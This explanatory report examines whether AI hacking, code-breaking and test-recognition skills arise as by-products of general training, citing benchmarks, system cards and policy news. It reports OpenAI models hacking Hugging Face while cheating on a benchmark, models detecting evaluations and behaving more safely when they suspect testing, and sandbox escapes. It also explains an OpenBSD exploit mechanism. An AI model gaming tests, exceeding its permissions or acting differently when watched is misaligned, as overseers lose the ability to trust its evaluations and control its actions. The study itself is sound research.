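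Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way overnight to run code on someone else's machine, and had a working attack by the next morning. The team wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give the model to organisations that maintain critical software, gave the same explanation, citing the model's scores on ordinary programming tests.

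### Why repair and attack overlap

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. Much like a programmer debugging an ordinary crash, the model would typically read the code, guess where it might fail, run the program to check the guess, and add debugging output where it needed more information. It repeated these steps until it gave up or could write a bug report with a demonstration.

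One of the flaws Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. When a report came in, the code checked the end of the reported range but not the start. This omission was usually harmless, but Mythos Preview found a second flaw. If one report removed the only gap on the list and also made the code add a new one, the system would try to write to a memory location that did not exist, and the machine would crash.

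An attacker could make this happen because OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range. The start had to be below one number and above another that was at least as large, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. But byte numbers wrap round to zero after about four billion, and OpenBSD compared them by subtracting one from the other. If the attacker put the start about two billion away from the real data, both subtractions overflowed and both conditions appeared to be true.

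A maintainer would need the same understanding to repair the fault by adding the missing check. A developer probably could not train a model to fix subtle bugs in unfamiliar programs without also making it better at finding them.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A model can find a weakness in a program (a *vulnerability*) without being able to turn it into a working attack (an *exploit*). Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that automated tests and human reviewers had missed. The vulnerability lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the proper area of memory, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn into an exploit.

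Exploit development is a harder test of the by-product claim than debugging, because few buyers of a coding assistant need it. Someone repairing a program can stop investigating a small memory error once they understand its cause, but an attacker has to turn the error into control of the machine, often by getting past defences designed to prevent this.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The benchmark uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and divides the work of exploiting them into 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later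 models got any further. Only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox that V8 uses to contain such errors, and it reached full code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model reached full code execution with the standard software, although one did so on two vulnerabilities with a proprietary set-up.

In the most quoted comparison, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, however, almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably, which is a big improvement but much less startling than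 181 against two.

The evidence for a leap in vulnerability discovery is weaker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so the project's partners were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

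Spending more money does help find bugs. Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Curl, a library for transferring data, was a useful test of Mythos Preview because it is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and several AI scanners had reportedly examined it already. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had. The start-up AISLE also claimed that small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

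Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were in judging which flaws were serious and in raising fewer false alarms, partly because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. The earlier models' skill is consistent with the by-product claim. If bug-finding improves along with coding, it should have risen gradually rather than suddenly in April 2026.

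### How far ahead of the trend

Epoch AI measured the jump with its Cyber-ECI, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at cyber tasks. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to some testers' use of an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on many of the first benchmarks were also near the maximum, which hid the difference. It would help to know what Anthropic trained the model on between those two versions, since that training evidently improved its cyber skill a lot.

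*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed an industrial simulation that no model had solved before.

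These simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

AISI has also estimated how quickly models progress to longer cyber tasks, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. It first estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. The evaluator METR, which makes similar measurements for software tasks, has also shortened its estimate, from about seven months to about four. One would expect similar rates if hacking is largely another kind of software work, but they are weak evidence of this, for the same reason that correlated test scores are.

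### Did general ability jump as far?

If cyber skill came entirely from general improvement, Mythos Preview's general scores should also have jumped, and they did. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Leading up to Mythos Preview, its models' scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

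*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis that uses the public ECI, describes a similar jump. The text puts Anthropic's progress in two months at what would normally take half a year, while the title puts it at more than eight months. These figures imply a gain of roughly four to six months over the usual pace. The Cyber-ECI's 7 months is slightly more, but its interval starts at 3, so the figures do not establish that cyber skill advanced faster than general ability. The two are also not directly comparable, because Epoch AI measured its 7 months from the trend across all leading models.

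Modest improvements at each step of an exploit could explain why successful Firefox exploits increased ninetyfold. An exploit is a chain of steps, and one failure can ruin it. If a chain has ten steps and the model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, the whole chain works in about 3 per cent of attempts (0.7 to the tenth power). If the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the chain works in about 60 per cent of attempts. The model would then complete about twenty times as many exploits, without any special training in exploitation.

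If cyber skill did run ahead, one possible reason is that Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which is closer to hacking than most subjects in a general index are. Comparing cyber skill with software scores alone would be fairer. Longer attempts also help. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Anthropic may also have used training tasks close enough to security work to teach it, without regarding them as explicit cyber training.

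Anthropic attributed the jump in general capability to advances by human researchers. After interviewing the people involved, it ruled out substantial help from AI models. It kept the details confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advances had anything to do with security.

### Leaving cyber tasks out of training

Anthropic's later general releases provide better evidence, because the company tried to limit their cyber skill. Starting with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it experimented with reducing cyber skill selectively. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about equal to it in cyber skill. The experiments may have had some effect, although cyber skill might have stayed level for that release even without them.

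According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8, but the model still improved at them as it became more capable in general. The natural comparison is with Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with their safeguards switched off. The last column, calculated from those results, shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

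| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets it took full control of | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

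OSS-Fuzz takes its open-source targets from the Google project of the same name and gives the model no hints about where the flaws are. Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding them, which supports the view that discovery comes with coding skill whether or not anyone trains for it. Exploit development also improved, from 2 complete exploits to 99 on ExploitBench, even though the model's developer was trying not to teach it. That could not happen in a fully contingent world, where every skill needs its own investment.

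A single general ability does not explain the table either. Opus 5 set new records on coding and professional tasks and beat Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on some of them, but it remained well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into exploits. Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5 on security tasks, though its announcement of Opus 5 neither confirms this nor rules it out. Fable 5 also costs twice as much as Opus 5, so it may be a larger model with more room for specialised knowledge.

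The difference matters less for some attacks. AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as both Mythos models at attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it had access to them. It completed "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 seems weaker at writing exploits for heavily protected software, but attackers can target many real networks through old software and reused passwords instead.

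Anthropic may not have left out everything that builds cyber skill. Fixing memory errors is ordinary programming work, so a developer could reasonably keep it in the training data while avoiding "cyber tasks". Opus 5 also learned from public internet text, which includes plenty of writing about security, and from synthetic data that other models had generated. The results show that cyber skill grows a great deal without deliberate security training, but not how much would remain if a developer removed everything related to security. A model trained that way might well be a poor programmer.

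Anthropic similarly attributed Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill to general capability. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and finished only 3.3 per cent of the CyScenarioBench challenges. So the by-product is small in some models, but it becomes large quite quickly as general ability increases.

### What developers chose to build

In July 2026, OpenAI models autonomously hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark (Epoch AI, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Much of the press coverage focused on what the models had done. Breunig responded in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* (2026) that although the attack was surprising, the abilities behind it were not, because AI companies had spent years developing them.

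He pointed to persistence, computer use and coordination with other agents. OpenAI's post-training team described its aim in job advertisements as "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and work with people and other agents. OpenAI had promoted an earlier coding model for its ability to keep going on long tasks. Anthropic had advertised that Opus 4.6 could split a complex job into parts and run several agents on them in parallel. The reason was commercial, since a coding agent that gives up early disappoints its users.

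Breunig's argument is compatible with Anthropic's claim that it did not train Mythos Preview to hack. Developers paid for persistence and computer use because coding customers wanted them, and hacking skill grew out of the combination. That skill is still a by-product by the definition used here. But his argument undermines the idea, which a word like "emerged" can easily suggest, that nobody could have predicted it. A few days after the attack, OpenAI wrote that a model's persistence could lead it to find and exploit weaknesses in its surroundings, and that earlier models had stopped when they ran into limits.

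Persistence is partly a propensity, but it also affects the results of capability tests. If a model stops after ten minutes, a test can't show whether it could develop an exploit that takes five hours. In one version of ExploitBench, the testing software prompts a model to keep trying if it stops early. Opus 5 captured an average of 10.14 of the 16 capabilities with these reminders and 9.62 without them, so it apparently needed little prompting to persist.

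### How the by-product acquired a price

Mythos Preview's hacking skill attracted customers almost immediately. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The project's terms restricted participants to cybersecurity work. Once their free credits ran out, they were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what Anthropic later charged for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

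In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualified security professionals access to its models with fewer blocks, and divided it into three levels. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak and a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Epoch AI.

Now that defenders pay for cyber skill, developers have a reason to train for it directly. The work suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can score it. Standard tools confirm whether a memory error is real, and ExploitBench checks all 16 capabilities without a human or AI judge. The same software could score practice attempts. Anthropic deliberately avoided cyber training for Opus 5, which suggests that such training is a practical option. As developers do more of it, less of any future improvement will be a by-product. It will also be harder to tell how much is a by-product, because training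 on coding will keep raising cyber skill at the same time.

Anthropic now handles cyber skill mainly by controlling who can use it. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the unblocked version, and pass Anthropic's checks. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so defenders pay nothing extra for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 has again improved at discovering vulnerabilities.

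A product that Anthropic sells to the general public therefore has the hacking skill, though filters restrict its use. In July, Epoch AI noted that only such restrictions at Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to this level of skill, because models that anyone can download had not yet reached it. The best-tested downloadable model, GLM 5.2, had cyber skills within the range of Claude models released four to seven months earlier.

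The filters also get in the way of customers who pay for coding. Opus 5 has a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic changed the rules for Opus 5 so that anyone can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because coding customers need this to write secure programs. Anthropic still blocks exploit generation, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with because they lack the source code. It expected Opus 5's filters to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 also blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong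 as before.

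## Code-breaking and research in mathematics

Mythos Preview found programming mistakes in several major encryption libraries. Such mistakes can make encryption fail, but correcting the code fixes them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the model could also find flaws in the mathematics of ciphers, which remain even when the ciphers are programmed correctly. This skill is closer to research mathematics than to programming, and few customers pay for research mathematics either.

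### Why a new algorithm can break a cipher

Two people who already share a secret key can use a *symmetric cipher*, which scrambles a message so that nobody can read it without the key. A browser and a bank that have never been in contact need *public-key cryptography*, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Public-key cryptography requires a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, a system from the 1970s, that calculation is multiplication. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. The simplest method, trying every divisor up to the product's square root, takes ten times as much work for every two digits added to the product. Better methods exist, and nobody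 has proved that there is no fast one. RSA is secure only as long as nobody finds a good enough algorithm, so a model that gets better at finding algorithms may also get better at breaking ciphers.

*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI might overturn the assumptions behind public-key encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a similar point in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Public-key systems rely on a handful of problems, and Green thought too few people had studied even the older ones to rule out undiscovered good attacks. He was less worried about symmetric ciphers, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle.

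### What the companies found

Anthropic's July results were attacks on two cryptographic systems. HAWK is a proposed method of signing digital messages, designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone builds a large enough one. It had withstood two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find an attack that halved HAWK's effective key strength. The model also improved the best attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, because HAWK was still a candidate and full AES remained unbroken.

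The later findings do concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies did not name the affected systems in the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

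VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to code-breaking. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 30 November, Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography. This attack is separate from the undisclosed findings, though the two are easy to confuse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.

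On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said the companies' discoveries affected some systems currently in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

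Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's private request, according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

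### Acquiring a capability and discovering it

Neither company has said in detail how it trained these models, so the evidence about where the code-breaking skill came from is indirect. Anthropic's July report attributes the skill to the "same capabilities" that had recently let models from several companies solve open problems in mathematics. The HAWK attack fits this explanation. Green noted that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

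Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which also suggests that the skill is a by-product. If it required dedicated training, both companies would have had to do that training at about the same time. They may have done so, and the mathematics they trained on could easily have included cryptography problems. No developer has published an equivalent of the Opus 5 results for cryptography, in which a model is tested on the subject after it was left out of training. Still, most of the skill seems more likely to come from general training in mathematics and reasoning.

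The findings came from deliberate searches. In the AES experiment, an Anthropic researcher built software that let Claude propose and test ideas, then asked it to improve on the best published attack. Early runs ended with messages that the cipher was too hard and that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so do not try. Over the next few days, the researcher sent three more substantive prompts, each telling the model to keep looking for something new and worth publishing. In their joint statement, both companies say they test their models' cryptographic skill on purpose, to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act.

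A developer *acquires* a capability when training produces it, and *discovers* it when somebody tests for it. The model may not change between the two. In August, Anthropic described a case from pure mathematics. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and mathematicians had so far shown this for at least 41.6 per cent of them. The model's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner, who contributed little except encouragement, told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum to 67.2 per cent.

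Anthropic called this result an "unintended byproduct" of Sumner's request, but Sumner did not train the model, so the ability behind the result must already have been there. In both this case and the AES experiment, the model first gave pessimistic answers, then succeeded after someone insisted. A developer that had stopped at the first answer could have reported in good faith that its model lacked the skill.

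Anthropic may have paid nothing extra for its models to acquire code-breaking skill as a by-product, but discovering the skill was expensive. The HAWK and AES attacks each used about $100,000 of computing at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. A company that thought only of sales might not have spent the money, and its models would have had the same skill without anyone there knowing. Weak demand for code-breaking can therefore delay a company's discovery of a skill its models already have, and a customer may discover it first.

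### Who pays for research mathematics

If mathematical training is the source of the skill, the market argument depends on why developers invest in mathematics. Direct demand is probably a small part of the reason. Banks, engineers and scientists pay for calculation and modelling, but few of them need a proof of an open conjecture. Those who want research results may be unable to afford them. Green, a professional cryptographer, said he did not have $100,000 to spend on such work.

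Companies rarely break down revenue by subject, so the best available evidence of demand comes from test scores. According to Epoch AI, most generations of Claude models have been better at software engineering than at mathematics, relative to other models, as one would expect if Anthropic follows its coding customers. The gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. Anthropic may have invested more in mathematics, or its general training may now improve mathematical ability more than it used to.

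Developers have a stronger reason to train models on mathematics. A computer can check the answers, and practice in mathematics sometimes improves a model's programming, science and planning, although the transfer is uneven. A company can therefore train on mathematics to sell a better coding agent. Research problems add to the supply of hard tasks, especially when the model writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

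Some code-breaking tasks are just as easy to check. As Green pointed out, if an attack can be run in practice, anyone can confirm that it recovers the key. Anthropic and researchers at three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers used to measure how well models can break them. Anthropic presents it as a way to track progress, but a developer could train on similar tasks, and any skill gained that way would not be a by-product.

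Prestige is the third reason, and mathematicians have complained about the publicity that comes with it. Michael Harris, a professor of mathematics at Columbia University, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that optimists and pessimists about AI both worry that industry publicity distorts the picture of mathematics. According to Harris, the subject's primary goal is to expand human understanding.

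Such complaints suggest that mathematicians are not the intended customers of these projects. An unsolved problem is a good test because the model cannot have memorised the solution, but an obscure one would work just as well. Companies that choose famous problems probably also want publicity. Futurism quotes OpenAI's announcement that its AI had been the first to autonomously solve "a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics".

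Harris co-wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Next Web, the declaration warns governments that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.

Prestige also brings in revenue, because a celebrated proof advertises the model to people who will use it for something else. But prestige does not fully explain why companies announce results quickly and are slower to disclose their methods. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024, more than a year before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, blamed commercial interest for such secrecy. A company that wanted only prestige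 would have less reason to hide its methods, so the methods probably have some value for building products.

If developers value mathematics more for training and prestige than for direct sales, they would keep improving their models at it even if they lost every research mathematician as a customer. The models would probably keep getting better at code-breaking too.

### Whether to restrict the research

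An attacker needs access to a model to use its hacking skill, but a thief who steals a written description of a mathematical weakness in a cipher can use it without the model. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Everyone who relies on a weakened cipher has to replace it, so a software company cannot fix the problem with a patch. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which had advance warning, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

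Replacing the cipher also does not protect messages that someone has already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature. This strengthens the case for keeping a weakness secret even after most users have switched.

Reuters reports that the NSA is considering rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

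*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts the need for secrecy while defenders respond, but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people can trust a cipher only because experts have spent decades publicly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries may find them first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the joint statement, which cites her, comes from two companies that would benefit from fewer restrictions, though these interests do not make the argument wrong.

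The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. A Reuters source said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could use up most of the time defenders have gained. The rules might also bar some foreign cryptographers from seeing their own work.

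Both sides would limit who sees a dangerous finding, so they disagree mainly about whether to keep searching. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser's position because a third company could probably do the same. Few attackers could afford the computing power needed to turn such progress into a working attack, which supports the NSA's position. A pause in cryptography research would slow the discovery of weaknesses, but later models would probably still get better at breaking ciphers as long as developers keep training them on mathematics. Developers would also be less likely to know how much better the models had become.

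## Situational awareness and the market for assistants

Developers test a model to learn what it can do, and they assume it will behave the same way in ordinary use. That assumption may fail if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Customers have no obvious reason to pay for this ability, but it is one part of situational awareness, and they do pay for other parts.

### Four abilities under one name

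The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as situationally aware only if it acts on what it knows about itself and its situation. Separating four abilities makes commercial demand easier to judge: knowing facts about oneself, recognising one's own output, telling a test from real use, and acting on such knowledge.

Customers want a model to know facts about itself and its surroundings. An assistant that does not know the date will make mistakes with a calendar. A coding agent needs to know which tools it has and how much room is left in its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Users also want a model to admit when it can't do a task. Developers can supply some of these facts in written instructions, but the model still has to apply them.

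There is less demand for a model that recognises its own writing, although an agent might work better if it could tell its earlier edits from a colleague's. Nobody asks for a model that can tell when it is being tested, and developers would mostly prefer not to have one, because it makes test results harder to trust.

A model can have one of these abilities without another. *Revising Stages-Oversight* describes a task, given to models from 2024 and earlier, in which the model had to reply in one language if the prompt came from a test and in another if it came from a real user. GPT-4o could classify the prompts when asked directly but failed to act on the difference. Claude 3 Sonnet acted on it but could not classify the prompts. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well throughout.

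### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Those experiments adapted part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024. The dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven task categories. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the tasks include tests of whether a model can state facts about itself, recognise text it has written, identify whether it is in use, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge.

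Laine and colleagues found that general knowledge scores only partly predicted scores on their situational awareness dataset. Chat models, which have had post-training as assistants, generally scored higher on the dataset than the base models they were made from, but not on general knowledge. Nearly all the text a model is trained on comes from pretraining, so if situational awareness came from that text alone, the two kinds of model should have scored about the same. Training a model as an assistant therefore appears to increase its situational awareness.

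Berglund, Stickland and colleagues suggested in *Taken out of context* (2023) that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whereas training on human ratings rewards it for accurate statements about itself. A base model asked "What are you?" may therefore answer as a human author would, even if its training data includes a great deal about language models.

Reminding a model that it was a language model also generally raised its situational awareness score. The model must therefore have had some of the knowledge already, and assistant training may partly teach it to apply to itself what it has read about models in general. Customers pay for that training, so commercial demand probably raises the overall score. But customers want only some of what the score measures.

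The results were different for the part about recognising tests, which mixed 200 real prompts from ChatGPT users with 200 benchmark prompts and asked models to tell them apart. Most models scored around or below chance, though a long explanation of the differences helped a few of the more advanced ones a lot.

*Revising Stages-Oversight* traced some of the failures to the wording of the questions. GPT-4o mini often misunderstood the question, and "yes" always meant that the prompt came from a test, so a model's general tendency to answer yes or no affected its score. With a clearer question, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat chance, while earlier models still did not. The best models of 2024 seem to have had the ability, but the original questions did not detect it.

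### Telling a test from real use

Needham, Edkins and colleagues ran a larger test of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

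*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Later papers disagree about how well people did. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a human AUROC of about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819. Nayan and colleagues used only chat transcripts, which may explain the difference, since agent transcripts seem to be easier to classify.

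Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, and corrected two weaknesses in the earlier method. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model, which understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The source of the real transcripts also affected the results, because every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with other models.

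Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Models within a family differ in more than age, however, since Haiku models are smaller and cheaper than Opus models. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, so the current maximum is probably above 0.89.

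The results depend heavily on how realistic the test is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI staff took records of their own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a model summarise the tasks, then re-enacted them with a simulated user and simulated tools. When shown a real and a simulated record side by side, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

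The models did better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Few people ask a commercial assistant to do that kind of work, so the task itself is evidence that the situation is simulated, even if the tools look realistic.

### What models mention without being asked

The experiments above measure a capability by asking a model directly whether it is being tested. In their *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models, developers more often count how many times a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. This count measures the model's propensity to mention testing, which can fall even as its ability to recognize a test improves.

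AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 17.1 per cent for the Opus 4.5 preview. When AISI asked the models to pick out the tests, however, the Opus preview was slightly better, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings.

Recent models differ widely in how often they mention tests. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, mentioned an alignment test (one that checks whether a model behaves as intended) in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Given the AISI results, the lower figure may not mean that the newer model is less able to recognise tests.

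According to a 2026 Anthropic system card cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a new model because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable. In earlier work by AISI and the research company Goodfire, answers that mentioned a test refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than other answers, which makes a model look safer than it may be in use. A developer that cared only about its published scores would therefore have little reason to reduce a model's ability to recognize tests.

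### Does the ability grow with size?

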